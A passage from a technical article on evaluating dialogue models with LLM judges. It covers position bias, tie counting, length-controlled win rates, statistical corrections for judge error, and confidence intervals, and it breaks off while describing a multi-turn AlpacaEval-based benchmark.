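A fixed order is the worst choice, and software can introduce one by accident. In one of Gondara and colleagues' tests, the program always put the candidate that came earlier in its list in slot A. The list order had almost nothing to do with quality, so each of the four list positions should have won about 25% of the time. Instead, Nemotron chose the first candidate on the list for 67.5% of questions, and DeepSeek chose the last for 44.6%.

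### How large the bias is

Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known early test of position bias in 2023. GPT-3.5 answered each of MT-Bench's 80 first-round questions twice, and three models judged each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. When their verdicts changed with the order, all three mostly favoured the first slot. Part of Claude's bias was towards the name "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it leaned towards the second slot instead.

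That test was deliberately hard, since the same model wrote both answers. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with other models, its verdicts were consistent on 67.5% of pairs against Claude-v1, which is close in quality, and 98.8% against the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined the bias on a far larger scale, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 verdicts. (Soumik's paper on reducing bias has the same main title.) It separates three properties of a judge. Repetition stability is how often the judge repeats its verdict on an unchanged prompt, position consistency is how often it picks the same reply after a swap, and preference fairness is how evenly it treats the two slots. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the study found the bias strongest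 when the two replies are close in quality, which agrees with the MT-Bench result. A comparison of one model with itself under two conditions is therefore especially exposed to position bias.

Newer judges vary widely in position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on MT-Bench in both orders and measured how far slot A's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A newer or more expensive model isn't always less biased. GPT-5.4 had a larger gap than GPT-4o (4.5) or its smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini (1.3). The researchers turned off built-in reasoning where a model had it, so the figures may not apply to judges that reason first.

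Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two judges with the most position bias, were also among the most repeatable. They scored 0.992 and 0.988 for giving the same result when rerun, where 1 is perfect. A judge that always answered "A" would also repeat itself perfectly, so rerunning a judge to show that it is reliable tests its randomness and not its position bias.

A small average bias can be misleading too. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 12 judges compare 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages, and scored each judge's position bias from −1 to +1. Qwen3-32B's average bias was only −0.01, but just 68.1% of its verdicts stayed the same when the replies were swapped. It picked the first slot both times in 4.9% of cases and the second slot both times in 5.7%, which nearly cancel in the average. Most of its other changes were between a tie and a win. Gemini 2.5 Pro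 had an equally small average bias, but 86.8% of its verdicts stayed the same. An evaluator needs both figures, because the average bias determines which side a fixed order helps, while the share of inconsistent verdicts determines how far a balanced score moves towards 50%.

The highest rates of position bias come from long texts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces LongJudgeBench, where creative writing samples average about 3,500 tokens and medical reviews about 4,800, compared with 194 for replies in MT-Bench. On creative writing, the share of pairs where the judge picked the same slot in both orders ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. On medical reviews, it ranged from 21.1% for Qwen3-32B with reasoning off to 55.6% for GPT-5.2.

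### Why published figures differ

GPT-4o-mini appears in several of these studies, and its results show how little a single published figure says about a judge.

| Study | What the judge compared | Verdicts that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Norman and colleagues | MT-Bench replies | 12.7% |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Replies in seven languages, on five qualities | 33.0% |
| Norman and colleagues | JudgeBench answers, labelled for correctness | 38.0% |
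| Chen and colleagues | Medical reviews | 48.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Creative writing | 78.7% |

Much of the spread probably comes from difficulty. MT-Bench includes many mismatched pairs, while JudgeBench asks the judge to tell a correct answer from a wrong one on hard problems. For the 16 judges that Norman and colleagues tested on both, the median share of changed verdicts was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench, perhaps because they could solve the problems themselves.

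Studies also define position bias differently. Chen and colleagues count a pair as biased only if the judge picks the same slot in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts every pair whose verdict does not exactly reverse when the order is swapped, including a win that becomes a tie. A judge that often declares ties will look worse under this broader definition. On 1,120 pairs, the paper's rates were 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

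Some changes after a swap are noise, since many judges give different verdicts even when the order stays the same. Separating this noise from position bias requires repeated runs in the same order. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran two judges 50 times on each of 29 questions and found that 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, but the order varied at random between runs, so that figure mixes position effects with noise. The paper also reports that response A won the majority on 72% of questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and treats this as a bias towards the first slot, which is doubtful. If the order was random, a judge that went by content would have chosen each slot about half the time, so its verdicts could have been this stable only if "A" meant a particular reply. In that case, the 72% may only reflect which replies the judge preferred.

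The direction of the bias also varies. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) describes GPT-4 as favouring the first position and ChatGPT the second. But in Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, strongly favoured the first. An evaluator should measure the bias with the same judge, prompt and replies used in the evaluation, including pairs as close in quality as those it needs to tell apart.

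### Whether longer conversations make it worse

No one appears to have published a measurement of how a judge's order consistency changes as the conversation gets longer. This is a serious gap because a loss of consistency could be mistaken for a change in the tested model.

Suppose a model wins 70% of the pairs that the judge decides on content, in every round. If position decides 10% of the pairs in the first round and 40% in the last, the model's score falls from 68% to 62% with a balanced order, even though the model has not changed. A model that wins only 30% on content would rise from 32% to 38% and seem to improve. When all the curves drift towards 50%, from both above and below, the judge may be the cause.

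The indirect evidence is inconclusive. LongJudgeBench's high rates suggest that length matters, but the kind of text evidently matters too, since five of its eight judge set-ups were less consistent on the longer medical reviews and three on the shorter creative texts. Chen and colleagues also plotted the judges' accuracy against the length of the text. If position decided more pairs in longer texts, accuracy should have moved towards 50%, since each such pair is right in one order and wrong in the other. They found no clear decline on either of the two sets that use pairwise comparison, but accuracy there was already between 46% and 59%, which left little room for a decline.

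*MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests multi-turn spoken dialogue, is more relevant to this question. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had almost no bias on MT-Bench, favoured the reply shown on top by 4.7%, while human judges favoured the bottom one by 1.8%. But the two tests differ in far more than length, and an overall figure cannot show whether the bias grows from round to round.

When the test question does not depend on the earlier conversation, an evaluator can test directly whether a longer history makes the judge's verdicts less consistent. The judge compares the same two replies in both orders, first without the history and then with 10, 20 or 50 rounds of it. Because the replies stay the same, any increase in inconsistent verdicts must come from the added history. Tracking the share of inconsistent verdicts by round in the main results is easier but less conclusive, since that share would also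 rise if the replies became closer in quality. With 200 swapped pairs per round, an inconsistent share of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

### Ties, forced choices and default answers

A judge that isn't allowed to declare a tie must pick a winner even when two replies are equally good. Suppose the replies are equally good on 40 questions out of 100, the tested model's reply is better on 36, and the reference is better on 24. If a tie counts as half a win, the tested model's correct score is 56%. The table shows what happens if the judge decides the 60 questions that aren't ties correctly.

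| Where the tested model's reply appears | Score if the judge can declare a tie | Score if it must choose and picks slot A |
|---|---|---|
| Always in slot A | 56% | 76% |
| Always in slot B | 56% | 36% |
| Random slot | 56% | about 56%, with extra noise |
| Both slots | 56% | 56% |

If the judge instead chose at random between equal replies, the expected score would be 56% in every row. The order swap would then underestimate how many replies were equal, because the judge would pick the same reply in both orders about half the time by chance.

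A prompt that tells the judge to answer "Response A" when it can't decide can cause the same problem, as can software that records A whenever it finds no readable verdict. In Mikhailov and colleagues' study, the three smallest judges gave a readable verdict only 63% to 74% of the time. With those judges, software that recorded A by default and always put the tested model in slot A would count 26% to 37% of comparisons as wins for that model without a readable verdict.

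If a scoring program defaults to slot A when it cannot read the judge's verdict, swapping the replies cancels the effect only when the default applies in both orders. Suppose the tested model's reply is clearly better and wins the forward run, but the judge's answer in the reverse run is cut off. The program then records a win for the reference, which is now in slot A, and the pair counts as half a win instead of a full one. Evaluators should treat unreadable verdicts as missing, rerun them and report how many remain.

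Forced choices also hide the share of ties, and *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that this share cannot be worked out from forced choices alone. A result of 60 to 40 could come from 60 real wins and 40 real losses, or from 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 ties that the judge split in the same proportion. Allowing ties avoids this problem, provided that the judge uses them.

### Remedies and their costs

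Judging every pair in both orders is the most dependable remedy, but it doubles the number of judgments. If the judge never declares a tie, Zheng and colleagues' rule of counting conflicting verdicts as a tie produces the same score as averaging the two verdicts. The rules differ when a reply wins in one order and ties in the other. That reply scores 0.75 under averaging and 0.5 under their rule.

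Neither rule removes the pull towards 50%, so scores from different judges aren't directly comparable, as Gondara and colleagues note about their own results. If one judge is consistent on 80% of pairs and another on 50%, and the model wins 65% of the consistent pairs with each, its scores are 62% and 57.5%. Dropping the inconsistent pairs would give 65% with both, but it would also discard the closest calls and exaggerate the model's lead. It is best to report the half-credit score alongside the percentage of inconsistent pairs.

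Evaluators who can collect only one verdict per pair can correct position bias statistically if the judge reports probabilities. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (2023) reweights these probabilities until each slot wins half the time. If slot A wins 60% of comparisons, for example, a 70% probability for the reply in slot A becomes about 61%. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) builds a similar shift into the model that ranks the candidates. Both corrections assume that good and bad replies are spread evenly across the slots. If the stronger model is usually in slot A, either correction will remove part of its real advantage.

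Correcting for position bias helps most when the judge is poor. In *LCES* (2025), which used pairwise comparisons to grade essays, the correction raised Mistral-7B's agreement with human grades on one dataset from 0.510 to 0.536, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.648 to 0.645.

A Bradley–Terry model can also include a term for order. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each model $i$ a score $s_i$ and each judge a position effect $b$, and predict the verdict from their sum:

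$$\log \frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j \pm b$$

The sign is plus when $i$ appears first and minus when it appears second. Unlike averaging, this estimates what the judge would choose without the position effect. If the scores differ by 0.8 and $b$ is 2, the better model wins 94% of comparisons when it appears first and 23% when it appears second. The average is 59%, but the better model would win 69% without the position effect.

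Whether $b$ can be estimated depends on the design of the test. If the tested model always appears in slot A against a single reference, a good model and a judge biased toward slot A produce the same data. Showing some pairs in both orders separates the two, as does a loop in which X appears first against Y, Y first against Z, and Z first against X. The differences in score cancel around the loop, leaving $3b$. Without swaps, though, circular preferences would look the same as position bias, so swapping some pairs is safer.

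Cai and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks with five order-sensitive judges, showing only 5% of the pairs in the less common order. The method still predicted human preferences about as well as it did with balanced orders, while pooling the verdicts and ignoring order did much worse. It assumes that a judge's position effect is the same for every pair, which fits poorly with evidence that position affects close pairs more. It also has no term for ties, which the researchers leave to future work. It is most useful for correcting a large set of unbalanced verdicts that would be expensive to repeat.

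Changing the prompt is easy but does not reliably reduce position bias. MT-Bench's standard prompt tells the judge to avoid position bias. When Zheng and colleagues used a shorter prompt without that warning, GPT-4's consistency fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two questions out of 80, and GPT-3.5's fell from 46.2% to 38.8%. The shorter prompt also dropped the request for an explanation, so removing the warning may not have caused even these declines.

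Adding three worked examples raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but it made each verdict about four times as expensive and did not improve agreement with people. Judging every pair in both orders without the examples would cost about half as much. With GPT-3.5, the examples moved most of the bias from the first slot to the second.

Asking the judge to reason step by step can increase position bias. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer cases of extreme position bias when judges answered without written reasoning. On LongJudgeBench, Qwen3-32B picked the same slot twice for 21.3% of the creative writing pairs with reasoning on and 16.0% with it off. For the medical reviews, the figures were 37.8% and 21.1%.

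## Turning verdicts into a score with an error margin

The same verdicts can produce different win rates, depending on how the evaluator counts ties, adjusts for reply length and corrects for the judge's mistakes. Each choice also affects the error margin, so the easiest approach is to make the choices in that order and calculate the margin last.

### Counting ties

Suppose two models each face the same reference on 100 questions. Model A wins 30, ties 60 and loses 10. Model B wins 55, ties 10 and loses 35.

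| What happens to ties | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Each counts as half a win | 60% | 60% |
| The evaluator leaves them out | 75% | 61% |
| Each counts as a loss | 30% | 55% |
| The judge has to pick a winner | 30% to 90% | 55% to 65% |

Counting each tie as half a win gives the two models the same score. Leaving ties out puts A 14 points ahead, because it discards 60 of A's comparisons and only 10 of B's. That score is still meaningful, but it measures how often a model wins when there is a winner. If the judge has to pick a winner every time, A could score almost anything, depending on how the judge chooses between replies it can't rank.

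Counting ties as losses makes scores hard to interpret. De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, which compared four ways of generating interviews. GPT-4o declared a tie in 32% of comparisons, so the average score had to be 34%. Llama 3.3, the other judge, declared a tie in only 17%, which raised the average to about 42%. Interviews written by Llama 3.3 scored 33% with GPT-4o as judge and 43% with Llama 3.3 as judge, mostly because there were fewer ties.

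Counting a tie as half a win is the best default. Readers can apply another rule if the report lists wins, ties and losses separately, as *Mem-PAL* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), a test of personalised assistants, does. But no rule can restore ties that the judge failed to declare. If the judge also scores each reply, the evaluator can count a small difference between the scores as a tie. The cut-off would need to come from human labels, because an evaluator who picks it after seeing the results can change the final score.

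A judge can miss many of the ties that people see. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 did so on 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5-mini on 7.4%. The judges agreed with people in 59.0% of ratings, or 76.3% once ties were dropped. If a judge gave all the ties that annotators called to the same side, the win rate would move by 11 points.

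How often people call ties depends on the question and on their instructions. In the multilingual data of Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators called a tie in 94.6% of safety judgments, 72.4% of truthfulness judgments and 13.8% of overall quality judgments. In 57% of the cases where the five best judges all agreed on a verdict that the annotator rejected, the judges had picked a winner and the annotator had called a tie. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), annotators could answer "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary, and the first five did so 5 times in 600 judgments. Before comparing a judge's tie rate with people's, an evaluator should check that both had the same instructions.

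### Allowing for reply length

Judges and people both often prefer the longer reply. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges picked it in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%. On overall quality, judges and people differed by only 0.2 points when the replies were within 25% of each other in length. When one reply was at least twice as long, judges favoured it 9.1 points more often than people did. Longer replies also tend to differ in content, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

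Reply length matters especially in conversation because it can change from round to round. *MTalk-Bench* reports that spoken-dialogue models typically regain coherence in multi-turn conversations by giving longer replies, and that model judges have a length bias. Such a judge could score later rounds higher because the replies are longer, which would hide a loss of quality.

A judge told to ignore length may still be influenced by it. De Baer and colleagues gave their judges this instruction, then checked whether length still predicted the verdicts. Longer interviews did slightly worse, but interviews with longer individual utterances did better, and the second effect was stronger. The researchers consider the instruction effective against bias toward longer texts, but they did not run the judges without it, so it is unclear what the instruction changed.

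A statistical adjustment is the main alternative. Dubois and colleagues designed length-controlled AlpacaEval to estimate what the win rate would be if the tested model's replies were as long as the reference responses. They fit a logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a win from a sum of three terms:

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{length difference}}{\text{its standard deviation}}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

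The logistic function turns the sum into a probability, and a sum of 0 gives 50%. The first term is the general difference in quality between the tested model $m$ and the reference model $b$. In the second term, $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect, and tanh flattens it so that a hundred extra words matter less when the reply is already much longer. The third term accounts for how hard each instruction is, with $\gamma_x$ as the difficulty of instruction $x$.

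The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of every instruction from the results of all the models on the leaderboard, then keep those values fixed.
2. Fit the other terms separately for each model, so that adding a new model doesn't change the old scores.
3. Set the length term to zero, recalculate the chance of a win on each instruction, and average.

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference, its replies are always one standard deviation longer, and $\phi$ is 0.8. Ignoring the instruction term, the sum is 0.8 × 0.76, or 0.61, and the model wins 65% of comparisons. Setting the length term to zero brings its score to 50%.

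Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models for concise or detailed answers. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own standard replies was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. The adjustment changed these rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap shrank much less, from 13.8 points to 12.2, though its raw scores were closer to zero. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, just short of the usual threshold for a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.07).

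### When length control removes real quality

The length adjustment treats padding and useful content alike. Suppose a user asks what to pack for a two-week trek, and the tested model lists 30 useful items while the reference lists 12. The judge rightly prefers the longer list. If this happens often, the regression attributes the wins to length, and setting the length term to zero removes credit the model deserved. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evaluator wants to compare replies as if they were equally long.

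The same problem can hide bad replies. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the reference and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the adjustment raised it to 25.9% because the losses coincided with short replies. The published version penalises large length effects, which lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

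A model could produce this pattern in a long conversation without anyone trying to cheat. If its replies shrink to one line after 40 rounds and leave out steps that the user needs, the regression may attribute the extra losses to length and hide a real decline. Reporting the raw and adjusted win rates together, with the average reply length in each round, is therefore safer.

The full regression also needs more data than most dialogue tests provide. AlpacaEval estimates instruction difficulty from more than 120 models, whereas an evaluator may have only one model and 80 new questions. A simpler version with only the model and length terms is feasible if some replies are about as long as the references. If every reply is much longer, the adjusted score is an extrapolation to reply lengths that don't appear in the data.

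### Correcting the judge's mistakes

Length is one cause of wrong verdicts, but an evaluator can also correct for wrong verdicts without knowing their cause. The correction requires a calibration set, which is a set of comparisons with human labels. The formulas below treat the human verdict as correct and assume there are no ties.

Let $w$ be the true win rate, meaning the share of comparisons in which people prefer the tested model. The judge's sensitivity, $q_1$, is the probability that it picks the tested model when people do. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the probability that it picks the reference when people do. The tested model can therefore get a win in two ways. People prefer it and the judge agrees, or people prefer the reference and the judge gets it wrong. Adding the two gives the observed win rate $p$:

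$$p = w\,q_1 + (1-w)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $w$ gives the correction:

$$w = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose the observed win rate is 55%, sensitivity is 0.85 and specificity is 0.75. The true win rate is then (0.55 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. The tested model's apparent lead comes entirely from the judge, which misses 25% of the reference's wins but only 15% of the tested model's.

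The formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. Those labels matter because the formula divides by 0.60 in this example, which makes any error in the numerator about 1.7 times as large.

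Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is simpler. It takes the judge's win rate and subtracts the average amount by which the judge overstated the human win rate on the calibration set. If the judge reports 55% on the main test, and on the calibration set it reports 58% where people give 50%, the corrected score is 47%. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human win rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

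$$w_{\text{PPI++}} = \text{human win rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the main test} - \text{judge's rate on the calibration set})$$

The method chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the error. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the score is almost the same as the human win rate. With $\lambda$ at 0.55, the example gives 50 + 0.55 × (55 − 58), or about 48%.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each method. The table applies its formulas to the judge above, assuming a true win rate of 50%, 100 human-labelled comparisons and 1,000 more labelled only by the judge.

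| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Judge's win rate, uncorrected | ±3 points, but around 55% |
| Human labels alone | ±10 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±14 points |
| PPI | ±9 points |
| PPI++ | ±8 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, but that interval doesn't contain the true value. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is centred on the true value but is less precise than an estimate from the 100 human labels alone. Even PPI++ is only slightly more precise than using those labels alone.

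### How the corrections performed on real votes

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes. They calibrated the methods on a random 10% of the votes, hid the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. For three of the six combinations of judge and opponent, the uncorrected win rate's 90% interval never contained the true value. The intervals from PPI++ and two closely related methods contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide. PPI's intervals were 35 to 44 points wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 76 to 96 points wide, out of a possible 100.

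None of these results strongly supports using the judge. Each calibration set held only 41 to 49 votes, but for a fairly even match, that many votes give a 90% interval about 25 points wide without the judge. The judges were too inaccurate to add much. For example, GPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of 0.64 and a specificity of 0.50 against Qwen3-235B.

Lee and colleagues got narrower intervals from Rogan–Gladen on older Arena data. They tested six models from 2023 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. The correction reduced the bias for all six. Those models probably differed more in quality, which makes them easier to judge, but none of the seven judges tested on this data was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest. To reach that accuracy, a judge must agree with people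 on about 85% of comparisons, assuming it makes both kinds of error equally often and the models are evenly matched. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

Disagreement among people also accounts for part of a judge's measured error. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two annotators agreed on only 65.1% of pairs even without ties.

Rogan–Gladen has an advantage over PPI when the calibration set differs from the main test. Suppose people prefer the model in 70% of early rounds and 50% of late ones, and all the human labels come from early rounds. With the same sensitivity and specificity as before, the judge reports 67% and 55%. The judge is 3 points too low on the early rounds, so PPI adds 3 points to the late score, giving 58%. Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. But Rogan–Gladen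 only works in this case if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across rounds, so it is still safer to label comparisons from every part of the conversation.

PPI handles ties easily because it works with averages, so a tie can count as 0.5. The Rogan–Gladen formula needs an extension with separate error rates for wins, ties and losses. An earlier paper, *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), uses Bayesian inference to estimate the true win rate. This improved accuracy on six datasets covering stories, summaries and instructions.

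### When the correction is unusable

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. GPT-5.2's J against Qwen3-235B was 0.14, so the correction made every error about seven times as large. The formula is undefined when J is 0. When J is negative, the judge picks the losing reply more often than the winning one, and evaluators should not rely on its verdicts.

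A correction can also fail when an evaluator measures the judge's accuracy on one model and applies it to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the uncorrected marks put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration set widened that deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3), which made the wrong conclusion look certain. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

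Separate calibration for each model didn't fully solve the problem. The Rogan–Gladen interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. PPI++ got the direction right but put the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. The judge marked each answer separately, so these errors may differ in size in pairwise comparison, but the formula is the same.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, both with confidence intervals. In a dialogue test, the evaluator should do the same for short and long histories. If J is clearly lower after a long history, using a single correction for both will create a false change in the win rate or hide a real one. If J is low, the evaluator should report the human labels alone and replace the judge.

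### The margin for a single win rate

Even with a perfect judge, a different set of questions would give a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from all those that the evaluator could have asked. If comparison $i$ has a score $s_i$ of 1, 0.5 or 0, and $\bar{s}$ is the win rate over $n$ comparisons, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

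The 95% confidence interval is the win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A common shortcut for the standard error, $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, assumes there are no ties. For models A and B in the first table, which both scored 60%, the shortcut gives a margin of ±9.6 points. The full formula gives smaller margins, ±5.9 points for A and ±9.1 for B, because a tie is closer to the average score than a win or a loss is.

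If the judge rules on each pair in both orders, the two verdicts should be averaged into one score before this calculation, because treating 100 pairs as 200 independent comparisons would make the interval too narrow. Collecting several replies to each question also reduces the variance. In one of Miller's examples, two replies per question reduce it by a third, and no number of replies can reduce it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against lowering the model's sampling temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variance.

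### Comparing two dialogue lengths

To test whether a longer history lowers the win rate, an evaluator should ask the same questions after a short and a long history, then compare the two scores question by question. Suppose a model wins 108 of 200 comparisons (54%) after a short history and 92 (46%) after a long one. If the evaluator treats these as separate samples, the drop is 8 points with a margin of ±9.8 points, so it could be due to chance.

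Suppose that 33 questions changed from a win to a loss, 17 changed from a loss to a win, and the other 150 did not change. Each question's difference is −1, +1 or 0. Using these differences in the formula above gives a margin of ±6.9 points, and the interval no longer includes zero. The margin shrinks because hard questions tend to be hard after either history, and taking the difference removes that shared difficulty. Readers can't do this calculation if the evaluator publishes only the two win rates.

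### Questions that share a history

All the formulas so far assume that comparisons are independent, but questions about the same material often are not. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the usual one. A clustered standard error corrects for this by treating each passage and its questions as a group. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered and paired errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions rather than their individual paraphrases. In a dialogue test, the unit to resample is the whole dialogue.

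Placing many test questions after the same stored conversation creates such a group. The conversation may make every reply that follows a little better or a little worse. For example, an argument that left the model terse might make them all worse. With only two stored conversations, adding more questions measures the effect of those two very precisely but gives no information about the effect of others.

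Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the win rate between dialogues, $D$ the number of dialogues, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single comparison's score, and $N$ the total number of comparisons. If each comparison uses a different question, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}}$$

If the spread between dialogues is 3 points and there are only two dialogues, the first part of the standard error is 3 / √2, or about 2.1 points. Adding more questions does not reduce it. The table shows the total standard error, in points, for win rates near 50%.

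| Comparisons in total | 2 dialogues | 20 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 20,000 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| No limit | 2.1 | 0.7 |

With two dialogues, increasing the number of comparisons from 2,000 to 20,000 barely reduces the error. Spreading the original 2,000 comparisons over 20 dialogues nearly halves it.

The evaluator also has to estimate the spread, and two dialogues are far too few for that. Resampling them can produce only three combinations. The standard correction for small samples raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 12.7, so a standard error of 2.1 points gives a margin of ±27 points. With 20 dialogues, the multiplier is 2.1. An evaluator with only two dialogues should show the result for each one and limit the conclusion to those conversations.

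A paired comparison removes only part of this error. If the short history is the beginning of the long one, anything about the conversation that affects both scores equally cancels out. But the win rate may fall more in some conversations than in others as they grow, and that variation remains. The same formula applies, with $\tau$ now measuring how much that change varies across conversations.

The choice of judge and prompt creates a similar error, because all the comparisons use the same judge and prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in two applications, safety and political ideology. On Chatbot Arena data, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of comparisons grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that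 still depended on the judge and prompt.

In the safety application, differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Messing estimated that three judges and three prompts would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running five prompts and eight repetitions with the same three judges would reduce it by another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. The judges in that test classified single replies as safe or unsafe, so the shares will differ for pairwise verdicts on dialogue. An evaluator can run a small pilot with several judges and prompts to find out which matters before paying for the full run.

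## Testing whether scores fall as conversations lengthen

A model's win rate may fall from the first round of a conversation to the last for reasons other than the conversation's length. The later questions may be harder, or the topics may differ. The amount of text may also vary, since ten rounds of short questions contain far less than ten rounds of code. If the reference responses come from a model that never saw the history, the judge may treat them differently in later rounds.

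In *ToolTurns*, Gholami, King and Flanigan (2026) gave nine tool-using models an initial request and two follow-ups, and measured how often they succeeded at each. Every model did worse on both follow-ups than on the initial request. The average success rate fell from 67.9% on the initial request to 59.7% on the first follow-up and 59.0% on the second.

The paper doesn't attribute this fall to the conversation. A simulated user wrote each follow-up in response to what the model had just said, so the requests varied in difficulty and differed between models. The judge also saw only the tool results for the current request, so it could reject a correct answer that reused earlier results. Nearly all of the average fall came at the first follow-up. That pattern fits a change in the questions or the marking better than it fits a gradual decline, although a one-time drop from having any history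 would look the same.

### Holding the final question fixed

Asking the same final question twice, once on its own and once after a conversation history, keeps the question's difficulty constant. Any difference between the replies must then come from the history or from chance.

A benchmark built from AlpacaEval's questions applies this design to win rates by placing each question after up to seven related rounds. A fixed model wrote the earlier replies, so every tested model continues the same conversations. In one example, the user first asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport and then, in the AlpacaEval question, asks the model to describe a winning play as a commentator. Each question has its own history, so hundreds of questions don't depend on the same two or three conversations.

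GPT-4.1 checked the conversations for coherence and flagged 64 rounds. The developers inspected these by hand, edited 22 and removed 39. GPT-4.1 also judges the replies, and the benchmark reports two win rates:

- The first compares the model's reply after the history with GPT-4's reply to the question alone. It can be set against the model's ordinary AlpacaEval score, which uses the same opponent.
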